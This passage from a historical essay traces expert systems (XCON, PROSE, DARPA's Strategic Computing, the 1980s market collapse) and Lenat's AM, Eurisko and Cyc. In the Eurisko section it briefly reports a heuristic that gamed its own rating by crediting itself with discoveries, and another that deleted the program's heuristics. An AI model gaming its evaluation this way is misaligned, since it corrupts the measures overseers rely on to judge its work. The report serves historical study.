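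Years of corrections improved XCON's results. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was 95 to 98 per cent accurate. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Digital claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system.

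### From 250 rules to 6,200

Haigh says the first release had 480 rules, counting only the rules about configuration itself. McDermott counted 772 in all, including those for general jobs such as counting parts and printing the results. Later figures come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

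| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could handle simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its mistakes on harder orders |
| Early 1980 | 772, including 480 about configuration | In regular use |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | McDermott's group had rewritten the program |
| December 1980 | 850 | The program had several new functions |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff had taken over maintenance |
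| About 1984 | 2,500 | The program covered all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing about a dozen every working day.

Mistakes account for only part of the growth. Of the 350 or so rules that R1 gained in the second half of 1980, about 100 supplied missing knowledge, and the other 250 extended it to new tasks. About 50 of those 250 let it configure incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without. Adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1, but a factory manager complained about it because the factory preferred to assemble what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. Another 100 rules dealt with customers' special requirements, and 100 more planned where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room.

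Building the version that Digital tested in 1979 took less than one person-year. By the end of 1980, 12 people at Digital looked after the program, including five who maintained the rules and three who collected component data. The rule maintainers needed about three months to learn the programming language. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updates "will quickly become obsolete".

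By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining all its internal expert systems, according to Haigh. Even if each had cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been under $12 million, well below the savings the company claimed for just two of the systems. XCON could therefore have paid for itself even if the company greatly exaggerated those savings. Few other companies could sustain a team of that size, which was one reason the market for expert systems later collapsed.

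### Why the rules became hard to change

In 1980 McDermott thought refining the rules was "quite easy". Once he had traced a mistake to a rule and consulted an expert, he often copied the rule and added a condition to the copy. Unwanted side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask.

But each copied rule shared most of its conditions with the original. When McDermott's group rewrote the program in 1980, they eliminated about 150 of its 750 rules by merging duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying the methods. The rewrite took four person-months. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was necessary but tended to produce a convoluted set of rules, and he expected to need at least one more rewrite.

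The power-supply rules show how a small change could go wrong. Suppose Digital introduces a weaker power supply, and an engineer edits the general rule so that it first looks up the electrical load in working memory. The general rule now uses an item that the adaptor rule does not, so OPS4 no longer treats the adaptor rule as a special case and must choose between them another way. If it chooses the general rule, it installs the power supply without the regulator. The adaptor rule then cannot correct the mistake, because that power supply is no longer available.

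To prevent this, the engineer has to make the same change to the adaptor rule and every other special case, but the general rule doesn't list them. In 1980 the average subtask had about eight rules, so one person could read them all. The number of pairs of rules that might interfere with each other grows from 28 with eight rules to 3,160 with eighty.

A single fact about the equipment could also affect rules in several subtasks. If a new channel could take ten drives instead of eight, the engineers might have to change both the rules that assigned drives to channels and the rules that checked whether the order had enough adaptors.

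Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and pointed to another cause, that the purpose of a rule is seldom clear. One condition might describe a physical limit while another might only make the rule apply at the right moment, and someone who cannot tell them apart does not know what is safe to delete.

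### Two repairs

In response, Digital began to rewrite XCON in a more structured rule language called RIME. The company also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while Digital was still writing it. They reported that the old version still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change.

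There is little evidence of how much work RIME saved. Digital still had its 59 maintenance staff two years later, but they also maintained other systems, and Digital might have needed more staff without RIME.

Yen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, an experimental system in which a rule only names an operation and separate methods describe how to carry it out in different situations. The programmer can state how the system should choose between methods, instead of relying on a hidden preference like the one in OPS4. They illustrated the idea with small examples and did not test it on a rule base of XCON's size.

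The telephone company AT&T made a more radical change in PROSE, a configurator for telephone equipment. According to Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), the company's engineers described what a valid product looks like and left the steps for assembling an order to other software. They wrote the descriptions in a description logic, a language for defining classes of objects and the relations between them. The description logic system works out which definitions an object fits, draws the consequences and detects contradictions.

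One type of shelf, for instance, has seven slots, which line cards share with monitoring cards. PROSE holds two facts about it, here slightly simplified:

line cards ≤ 7 − monitoring cards

line cards = (lines ÷ 28) − common units

A common unit is a bundle of power and interface circuits. If a customer wants 196 lines and two monitoring cards on a shelf with one common unit, the second formula requires 196 ÷ 28 − 1 = 6 line cards, but the first allows only five. PROSE reports the conflict and lets the customer decide which requirement to give up. The engineers do not have to give one formula priority over the other, because a valid shelf must satisfy both.

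The same descriptions could generate a new configuration or check one that a customer had worked out by hand. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, the engineers edited only the product descriptions, which updated the sales, engineering and customer-service versions of the program. The software also checked the descriptions against each other as it loaded them, so it caught many mistakes before anyone placed an order. PROSE could get a specification to the factory at the push of a button, which had usually taken seven to fourteen days when specifications were prepared by hand.

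This is good evidence that a better notation makes rules easier to maintain, although it comes from the people who built the system, and they did not measure how much labour the notation saved. They kept the logic fast by leaving out "not" and a full version of "or", which would be a serious restriction in some fields but caused them no major problems. They also needed a lot of conventional software, and product knowledge made up only 15 per cent of the first configurator's code.

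PROSE also needed updating. Wright and colleagues noted that some AT&T products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and that the programmers did not control the timing. A consistency check cannot detect that a shelf now has eight slots if every description still lists seven.

### Rules for things that people design

XCON shows that people can write down enough knowledge for a demanding commercial job and keep it useful for years. This counts against any claim that hand-built systems cannot do expert work outside the laboratory. But the job was narrow, so XCON provides little evidence about whether people could build general intelligence by hand. The choice of computer also helped the project succeed. McDermott nearly began with Digital's older PDP-11 range, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He later thought that if he had, Digital would probably never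 have adopted the system.

XCON partly supports the claim that handcrafting costs too much. Each change became harder as the rules multiplied, and the program needed a permanent staff, but Digital kept paying for it and apparently profited from it. The evidence on adaptation is clearer, since XCON could not adjust to a new disk drive until somebody added the drive's description and any new rules it required.

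A learned system trained on past orders would have needed updating too, because those orders contained no examples of a drive that Digital had not yet sold. Some of AT&T's rules came from marketing decisions, which nobody could have worked out by studying the equipment. In both companies, people decided what counted as a valid product, so they could write the decision down as soon as they made it, without waiting for examples. By contrast, nobody designed soybean diseases, so a pathologist can describe them only from experience. Manufacturers still use configurators built on written rules and constraints, which somebody has to update when the products change.

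## The national programmes of the 1980s and the collapse of the market

In the 1980s, almost every article on expert systems cited XCON as proof that they saved money, and other companies wanted similar savings. According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), industry was investing about $1 billion a year by 1985. Governments funded more ambitious work, hoping that methods that had succeeded on narrow tasks would soon produce machines that could see, converse and plan. Within a decade much of the market had gone, and the two best-known government programmes had ended without producing such machines. Several causes of this collapse had nothing to do with where the programs got their knowledge, although people often cite it as proof that intelligence cannot be handcrafted.

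### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It ran for ten years and cost more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million. The ministry wanted computers that people could talk to in ordinary language and that could reason from large stores of knowledge.

The project's researchers bet on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that a pump feeds a tank and the tank feeds a boiler, and the rule is that anything feeding the tank also supplies whatever the tank feeds. Asked what supplies the boiler, the computer finds the pump, although nobody wrote a procedure for finding it. A computer with many processors can try several rules at once, so the researchers designed parallel machines for this work and aimed for 100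 million to a billion logical inferences a second.

Researchers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but not the conversational machines the ministry had hoped for. Few companies wanted special hardware for an unfamiliar style of programming while ordinary computers were improving so quickly. A faster inference engine also does not supply missing rules. In *Strategic Computing*, their history of the American response, Roland and Shiman (2002) credit the project with strengthening Japan's computer research, but conclude that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

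The project had more effect on budgets abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, who had started DENDRAL, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Britain set up the Alvey programme, with £350 million for computing research, and American companies formed a research consortium called MCC, where the Cyc project began.

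### DARPA's plan

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for Shakey, ran the largest American programme. It set out its plan in *Strategic Computing* (1983) and estimated the cost at $600 million over the first five years. The programme had three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

DARPA justified the programme with an example of brittleness. In a recent war, four aircraft had approached a computer-controlled radar together and then split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost them all. The fix to its logic was simple, but nobody in the field could make it, and programmers at home took several days to write new software and send it out by air.

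DARPA's remedy was to give computers much more knowledge and the speed to use it. A reconnaissance vehicle might then cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's navigation system would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply rules 7,000 times a second, while expert systems of the time had 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would require at least 10 billion instructions a second, 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could manage.

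### One shell for every purpose

Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman write that its central aim in expert systems was a "generic" shell that a programmer could load with knowledge of any subject and put to work. DARPA gave the job to two young Californian companies with close ties to Feigenbaum. Teknowledge received an initial $1.8 million and IntelliCorp $1.3 million.

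IntelliCorp's shell was supposed to help collect knowledge, reason about hypothetical situations, make plans, revise its conclusions when an assumption changed, and explain how it had reached them. Researchers had worked on all of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them in one program, and IntelliCorp also failed to do so. After its research leader left in 1987, the remaining staff each worked on their own part of the problem, and the parts did not fit together. Teknowledge's shell arrived late and without much of what the company had promised.

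The mathematician and computer scientist Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and told both companies to expect no further money for their shells. He believed that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for particular tasks, not through any general principle. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, later came to a similar view, writing in 1993 that the expert-system technology of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

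This failure is some evidence that general intelligence cannot be built by hand, because generality was the explicit aim. But two small companies with a few million dollars each were not a decisive test. The failure also suggests that adding more abilities to an inference engine was harder than DARPA had expected, even before anyone filled it with knowledge.

### The vehicle and the van

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled box the size of a small lorry. In May 1985 it followed a road near Denver for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. That November it passed a harder test that included stretches at up to 10 kilometres an hour.

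The vehicle found the road by detecting its edges, using methods that University of Maryland researchers had written. The results varied with the weather and the time of day. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt tracked in by other vehicles confused it, and in autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface. One method assumed that the ground was flat. Another allowed for hills but failed on curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Another contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park.

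DARPA made these problems worse by adding public demonstrations to the schedule. Martin Marietta's engineers concentrated on passing each one and had little time to try riskier ideas. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987.

Carnegie Mellon University had meanwhile built its own test vehicle, a converted van called Navlab. Chuck Thorpe, one of the researchers, said it carried computers, sensors and graduate students on board. On its early runs in 1986 it moved at ten centimetres a second, but the researchers did not have to impress visitors and were free to fail. Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau, a student there, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer the van by imitating a human driver, so nobody had to write down what the edge of a road looks like. None of the Navlab vehicles up to 2002 could do what DARPA had planned in 1983, but Roland and Shiman judged them far more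 capable than any self-driving vehicle when the programme began.

### What went well

Speech recognition did better than vision or the generic shell. DARPA had set a target of understanding 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise. They relied on statistics gathered from recordings and text. For example, a program could choose "right" over "write" after the word "turn" because "turn right" was common in its data and "turn write" was rare.

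The programme's results depended on the difficulty of each task and target as well as on the method. Its work on understanding written English also beat its targets, at a time when most such systems still used hand-written grammars. So although one funder backed both methods, the results are not a controlled experiment showing that learning works better.

Hand-built planning programs also succeeded. The navy received two useful expert systems, one to track the readiness of the Pacific Fleet and the other to compare the fleet's strength with an enemy's. Developers tested the fleet software near the headquarters at Pearl Harbor, using the same incoming data as the headquarters staff, and experienced officers told them what to change.

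The best-known success was DART, which helped the American military plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991. People have claimed that its contribution to the war justified everything DARPA spent on AI under Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without giving financial figures to support it, and it is hard to put a price on a better transport plan. DART is still good evidence that hand-built planners can be valuable when the relevant facts, such as which units have to go where, are already in a database.

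Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing produced important components but failed to connect them into intelligent machines. John Alic, in *Computer technology* (2003), his review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, called it misleading to label the programme a failure, because it had many changing aims and complex technologies take decades to mature. Both judgements seem fair, since DARPA missed its main stated goal but much of the research was still worth paying for.

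### Shells and Lisp machines

The commercial boom rested on expert-system shells, which customers filled with their own rules, and Lisp machines, which were workstations designed to run programs in Lisp, the main language of AI research. Peter Hart, who had worked on Shakey and helped found an expert-systems company in 1983, recalled that new ones seemed to appear at a rate of "one a week".

Lisp machines ran AI programs quickly and came with excellent programming tools. But companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and could spend more on improving them. Once workstations ran Lisp well enough, customers had little reason to buy a special machine, and the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987.

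The shells had a different problem. Senator explains that most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting and writing down the knowledge, which an empty shell left entirely to the customer. Buyers wanted a finished product for their own industry.

| Company | Main business | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Shells and consulting | Merged with another firm in 1989; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
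| IntelliCorp | The KEE shell | Turned to building custom systems; sold its assets in 2019 |
| Inference Corporation | The ART shell | Another company bought it in 1999 |
| Carnegie Group | Consulting and tools | The British firm Logica bought it in 1998 |
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | Failed by the early 1990s |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | Lisp machines | Failed by the early 1990s |

The four software companies outlived the boom by a decade or more. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp did so largely by building systems for one client at a time. So some demand for hand-written knowledge remained, but meeting it required skilled people for each job, whereas investors had hoped for a product that a company could write once and sell thousands of times.

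### The warning of an AI winter

Some researchers foresaw the trouble. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 meeting, later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a worst case five years ahead, in which DARPA's vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation came to nothing, every start-up failed, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people were already calling this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

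The panel disagreed about the danger. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about large companies whose new AI groups consisted of people who had read a book on the subject. He feared that their managers would be disappointed and complain to the government. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that faster machines running 30,000 rules would solve the remaining problems. John McDermott, who built XCON, did not support Drew McDermott's scenario. He expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying.

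A year before investment reached $1 billion, someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON. John McDermott named several, including two more at Digital, but admitted he did not know how much money the systems outside Digital were saving.

Much of the worst case came true. Haigh describes in a later Communications of the ACM article, *Between the Booms*, how investors stopped backing AI start-ups and research grants became harder to get. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Companies continued to automate decisions with written rules, but now called the rules "business logic". University courses survived, however, and Haigh found no sign that established AI professors left the field in large numbers.

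### Why the market collapsed

Brittleness and maintenance costs are the causes that most directly support the argument against hand-building. Digital kept a permanent staff to update its rules, but few other companies could afford to.

The shortage of skilled people made the problem worse. A DARPA official told Schank that the agency had more research money than scientists to spend it on. High salaries then drew researchers into companies. Customers who had bought software to replace scarce experts found they had to hire AI specialists, who were also scarce. More training might have eased the shortage, but writing rules would still have taken a lot of skilled labour.

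Other causes of the collapse would have hurt learned systems too. Senator notes that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saves little of the doctor's time. He also cites the example of an airline reservation, which several employees may handle over several days. The core of a reservation system is its database, and an AI program that cannot work with that database is of little use. Many expert systems were standalone programs that ran on special hardware and were written in a language the customer's other programmers did not know.

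Lisp machines failed because of hardware economics, since the same expert systems could run on the workstations that replaced them. Politics also contributed, because when Congress forced automatic spending cuts in the mid-1980s, President Reagan protected his missile-defence programme and the cuts fell more heavily on programmes such as Strategic Computing. Inflated promises made disappointment almost certain, whatever the technology could do.

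Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in universities and company laboratories built impressive prototypes, start-ups with academic connections sold the software, and work in both fields won Turing Awards. But only relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most successful companies. Haigh argues that expert systems did not catch on because most companies could not build up the skills to use them effectively.

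The comparison rules out some easy explanations, such as universities being unable to produce commercial software or customers being unwilling to buy an empty program and fill it themselves. A relational database also arrives empty, but most of what goes into it is records a business already keeps, such as orders and wages, which a clerk can enter. To fill a shell, somebody has to get knowledge out of an expert's head and turn it into rules that work together. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck therefore probably explains much of the difference, although two products are too few to prove it.

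The collapse is fair evidence that handcrafting costs too much for most companies, even in narrow fields. It is much weaker evidence that handcrafting is impossible, because customers were buying tools for particular jobs and stopped when the tools did not pay for themselves. Learned systems did not drive expert systems out of the market either. Many companies that gave up expert systems went back to human judgement and ordinary software, which people also write by hand.

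### One winter or two

Senator gives the usual account of two AI winters. The first lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980, after a critical report to the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Haigh denies that the first one happened. He accepts that AI had prominent critics in the 1970s, but finds that the research community grew steadily. Membership of the main AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. He regards the slump that began in the late 1980s as the only real winter, and thinks it lasted two decades.

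The two accounts partly measure different things, since a few leading laboratories can lose their grants while the number of researchers elsewhere rises. Haigh also warns that the history is too centred on Britain and the United States. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. If he is right about the 1970s, AI had gone through only one full cycle of boom and bust, which is little evidence that such cycles are regular.

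Senator and Haigh agree that the techniques outlived the market. Senator points out that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, and that AI research influenced object-oriented programming, now a standard way of organising software. Haigh adds that written rules became central to network security. Expert systems disappeared partly because they became ordinary parts of other programs, which people no longer called AI.

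Senator's main purpose is to compare that boom with the present one in language models. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, over eighty times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. The 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence had nine papers with "expert" in the title, while the association's 2025 conference had 264 that named large language models. Lisp machines were a niche product, whereas today's specialised chips come from some of the world's richest companies and fit into ordinary data centres.

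Senator suggests three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, as with expert systems; a gradual settling into realistic uses; or a transformation of the world that justifies the excitement, as with the internet. He hoped for the second but did not rule out the third, and language models have advanced a great deal since he wrote. His warnings about exaggerated claims and poor integration could apply to any technology. The parallel between expert systems and language models is weaker when it comes to the effort of acquiring knowledge, because a language model takes most of its knowledge from existing text. A company can start using one without first interviewing its experts and writing thousands of rules.

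## Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to tell a story about a medical expert system that diagnosed measles in his rusty car. He had told it about reddish spots, and it had no rule that cars do not catch diseases. Lenat thought that expert systems would stay brittle until they had the general knowledge that every adult shares. In 1984, after building two programs that were supposed to make discoveries on their own, he started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down. It became the longest and broadest attempt to build general intelligence by hand.

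### AM and its agenda

The first program, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. Lenat gave it about 250 heuristics and 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, but no concept of number or proof. Each concept had 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, estimated worth and so on, most of which were empty at the start.

AM kept an agenda, which was a list of possible tasks with reasons for doing each one. It repeated three steps:

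1. Take the task with the best supporting reasons, such as finding examples of equal lists.
2. Run the heuristics that are relevant to that task.
3. Carry out what they recommend, which might be to fill in a blank, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda.

AM found very few examples of equal lists. One of its heuristics recommended that if a test hardly ever succeeds, a looser version may be more interesting. The test for equality went roughly like this:

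> Two lists match if both are empty, or if their first items are the same and the rest of one list matches the rest of the other.

Deleting the condition about the first items leaves AM with a test of whether two lists have the same length. Another heuristic then replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat named these strings "Numbers".

AM then defined multiplication and divisors. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with the fewest divisors, including the primes. When AM restricted addition to primes, it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It rediscovered hundreds of known concepts, but Lenat acknowledged that it found no new mathematics entirely on its own. Eventually only dull tasks remained on its agenda. Its heuristics suited sets and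 simple arithmetic, and it could not write new ones for the fields it had moved into.

### Where the discoveries came from

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of a wider fault in AI research, that people built impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work. Lenat's thesis described the heuristics in English. One of them rated a certain kind of conjecture as interesting if it was "frequently used", but Lenat did not specify how often. He had not published the code, so nobody else could check. He conceded that the 243 rules in the thesis were really about 150 blocks of code, some of them very large. This matters because a vague rule can hide a good deal of the programmer's own intelligence.

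In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown explained AM's success by the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and many of these changes produced a meaningful mathematical concept. Deleting one condition from the test for equality, for example, produced a test for equal length. In most languages, a random deletion would have produced nonsense. AM's success therefore depended on people having given it a language that suited its subject.

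Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found another limit after rebuilding parts of Lenat's programs. The heuristic that led from lists to numbers could recognise only a few ways of altering a list. It produced strings of identical symbols, which gave it nothing further to work on, so AM used it only once. Lenat, not the program, saw that the strings were numbers. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a failure in method, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. That is a little harsh, since Lenat had tried removing and adding concepts, and AM was almost as productive when he gave it some plane geometry.

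### Eurisko

The next step was to let a program discover heuristics as AM had discovered concepts. This proved much harder than Lenat expected, because small changes to a heuristic's Lisp code almost always made it useless or worse. *EURISKO* described a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions, so that a small change would usually make sense.

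Eurisko worked in eight fields, including number theory and chip design, but became famous for a game. In the Traveller tournament, each player designed a fleet of up to 100 warships on a fixed budget. Most built about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mainly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, and a few that were almost impossible to hit. It won easily in 1981, according to the journalist George Johnson, and Lenat won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had checked the program's work every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding others. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the first victory and Eurisko with 40 per cent.

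Lenat had good reason to check Eurisko's work. One new heuristic got nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko found something valuable. Another was a rule to delete all heuristics the program had written, and Eurisko happened to delete that one first. Lenat had to put part of the code where the program could not change it.

Eurisko also stopped making discoveries, because its heuristics for finding new heuristics ran out. Lenat concluded that people avoid this by drawing analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of surrounding an infection as if it were an enemy army. He saw no way to get this knowledge into a machine except by writing it down. Cyc was therefore preparation for machine learning, and Lenat never expected to write down everything an intelligent machine would need.

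### The plan for Cyc

Lenat argued that common sense had to be written by hand at first because a machine needs some of it before it can learn more by reading. His example, in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), was a box in a pen and a pen in a box. A reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens to choose the right meaning of "pen", but a machine that cannot choose the right meaning cannot learn those sizes by reading. Lenat held that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", so his staff would first write about a million assertions, a stage he called priming the pump. The machine would then learn by reading and conversation, and finally by doing its own experiments once it had caught up with human knowledge.

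The American research consortium MCC gave Cyc a home for its first decade. The original plan was to encode 400 encyclopaedia articles of different kinds, then 30,000 more by copying and editing the first ones. But encyclopaedias leave out what their writers assume that everybody knows, and this was the knowledge that Cyc needed. One of the team's first tests was a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To make sense of them, a reader needs to know about death and war, and why a general might mourn an old enemy. The staff turned to writing down facts of that kind, such as these from Lenat's article, in paraphrase:

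- People have to be awake to eat.
- People's noses are usually visible, but their hearts are not.
- Nobody can remember an event that has not happened yet.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

They wrote these in a logical language called CycL. In simplified form, the first might be "(implies (eating ?X) (awake ?X))", where ?X stands for any person. An inference engine combines such statements. Suppose somebody asks whether Napoleon ate lunch on New Year's Day in 1822:

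1. Napoleon died in 1821.
2. A person who has died is not alive at any later time.
3. A person has to be alive to be awake.
4. A person has to be awake to eat.
5. Therefore Napoleon did not eat lunch that day.

Like other expert systems, Cyc can show these steps to explain its answer. General rules greatly reduced the amount its staff had to write. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and the staff would have needed up to a million rules to record that surgeons are seldom masons, doctors are seldom plumbers and so on. They instead wrote one rule that treats any two occupations as more or less unconnected unless one is a type of the other.

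### Contexts that disagree

Most of these assertions are false in some situations. A surgeon operating on a heart can see it, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness. In ordinary logic, a contradiction allows a program to prove anything, so the staff could not put every statement in one list.

Cyc assigns each assertion to one or more contexts, which the staff called microtheories, and each context has its own assumptions. The everyday-life context includes the assumptions that there is enough light and that people can see. If the program copies the assertion that people can see each other's noses into another context, it has to add a condition for each assumption that the new context lacks. The assertion then becomes "if there is enough light, people can see each other's noses", which is consistent with total darkness because the condition fails there. Similarly, Cyc can hold a context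 in which vampires exist without concluding that they exist in Texas.

By the early 1990s, Lenat's team had given up on making Cyc globally consistent and was using contexts to do without it. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, nevertheless suggests that Cyc fell short partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. Contexts also created extra work. In 2010 Jordi Conesa and colleagues studied the version of Cyc that the company offered to researchers, and found that even a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right context for a new assertion. Some contexts lay 50 levels down in the hierarchy.

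Lenat's team began with certainty factors like MYCIN's but abandoned them. Lenat wrote that the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats most assertions as true by default, records that some are more likely than others, and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

Searching so many assertions was slow, so the programmers added specialised reasoning modules that each handled one type of problem quickly. By 2007 Cyc had more than a thousand of them. In 2010 the programmers turned off the most general module because the system ran faster without it. Cyc thus came to depend on hand-written reasoning methods as well as hand-written knowledge.

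The early Cyc was brittle too. It once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it was melted. The staff had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but hadn't thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

### Forecasts and results

Lenat repeatedly predicted when Cyc would begin to learn for itself. Liu (2025) collected these forecasts from forty years of papers, talks and interviews, along with the available figures on Cyc's size.

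| Date | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The staff would encode some 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 1993, with about 150 person-years of work | The team switched to common sense that encyclopaedias leave out |
| 1989–1991 | Cyc would learn mainly by reading from about 1995, and by about 2000 nobody would consider having a computer without it | In 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written assertions, and the staff were still adding more |
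| 1995 | Cyc would learn by reading and discovery within about ten years | In 2006 a system for translating English into CycL got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | With help from the public, Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and would have learned everything people know by about 2011 | Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015 |
| 2015–2016 | The general knowledge was almost complete, and most of what remained was specialist | Cyc had about 30 million assertions by 2022, and in 2023 people still checked each new one |

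Liu estimates that Cyc has taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or $100,000 per person-year. Haigh gives figures of 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These cannot be for Cyc alone, because in 1995 Lenat put the work so far at one person-century, which 400 researchers would have completed in three months. Haigh's figures probably cover the whole consortium, which had several other research programmes. Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc in the mid-1990s, says on its website that Cyc received $100 million over its first decade. That is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's figure, since it comes to $1 million per person-year. Liu pieced the totals together from scattered statements, but they are at least consistent with each other.

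If they are right, the project received roughly the labour Lenat had asked for. Haigh reports that Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc would learn the rest by reading. That is two-thirds of Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years.

Lenat could fairly have replied that much of the work didn't serve the project's goals. He said in 2005 that perhaps only half of Cycorp's funding had moved the project in the direction it needed to go, because the company had to take whatever contracts it could get. Even so, half of 2,000 person-years is far more than the 150 he first planned.

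If Cyc's existing knowledge made it easier to add more, new knowledge should also have become much cheaper. Liu calculates that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. The existing knowledge may have begun to help, but by then Cycorp was also doing more work for commercial customers. Their business rules may already have been in writing, and written rules are easier to encode than a person's unspoken sense of how the world works.

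### What people used Cyc for

Cycorp made its money from government agencies and large companies. Its known projects include a thesaurus for a drug company, a tool for assessing the security of computer networks and a database on terrorism for American intelligence analysts. The terrorism database held more than 200,000 assertions about groups, people and attacks. An analyst typed a question, chose among Cyc's interpretations of it and received answers with the reasoning behind them.

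At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped researchers find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example of a request for patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation that drains fluid from around the heart. Software that only matches words might miss a patient whose record names a species of bacteria without using the word "bacteria". Cyc could use its general knowledge to make the connection. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of Cyc's total, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already in the system.

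That is the best evidence that general knowledge, once written, can serve a new purpose. It would mean that Cyc had partly overcome the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. But the figures come from Lenat, and they do not show whether a smaller system built only for heart surgery would have answered the same questions as well. Liu found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over the ordinary database and expert-system methods of companies such as Oracle and IBM. In unverified online accounts, people describing themselves as former employees say that programmers often hand-coded an answer that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles.
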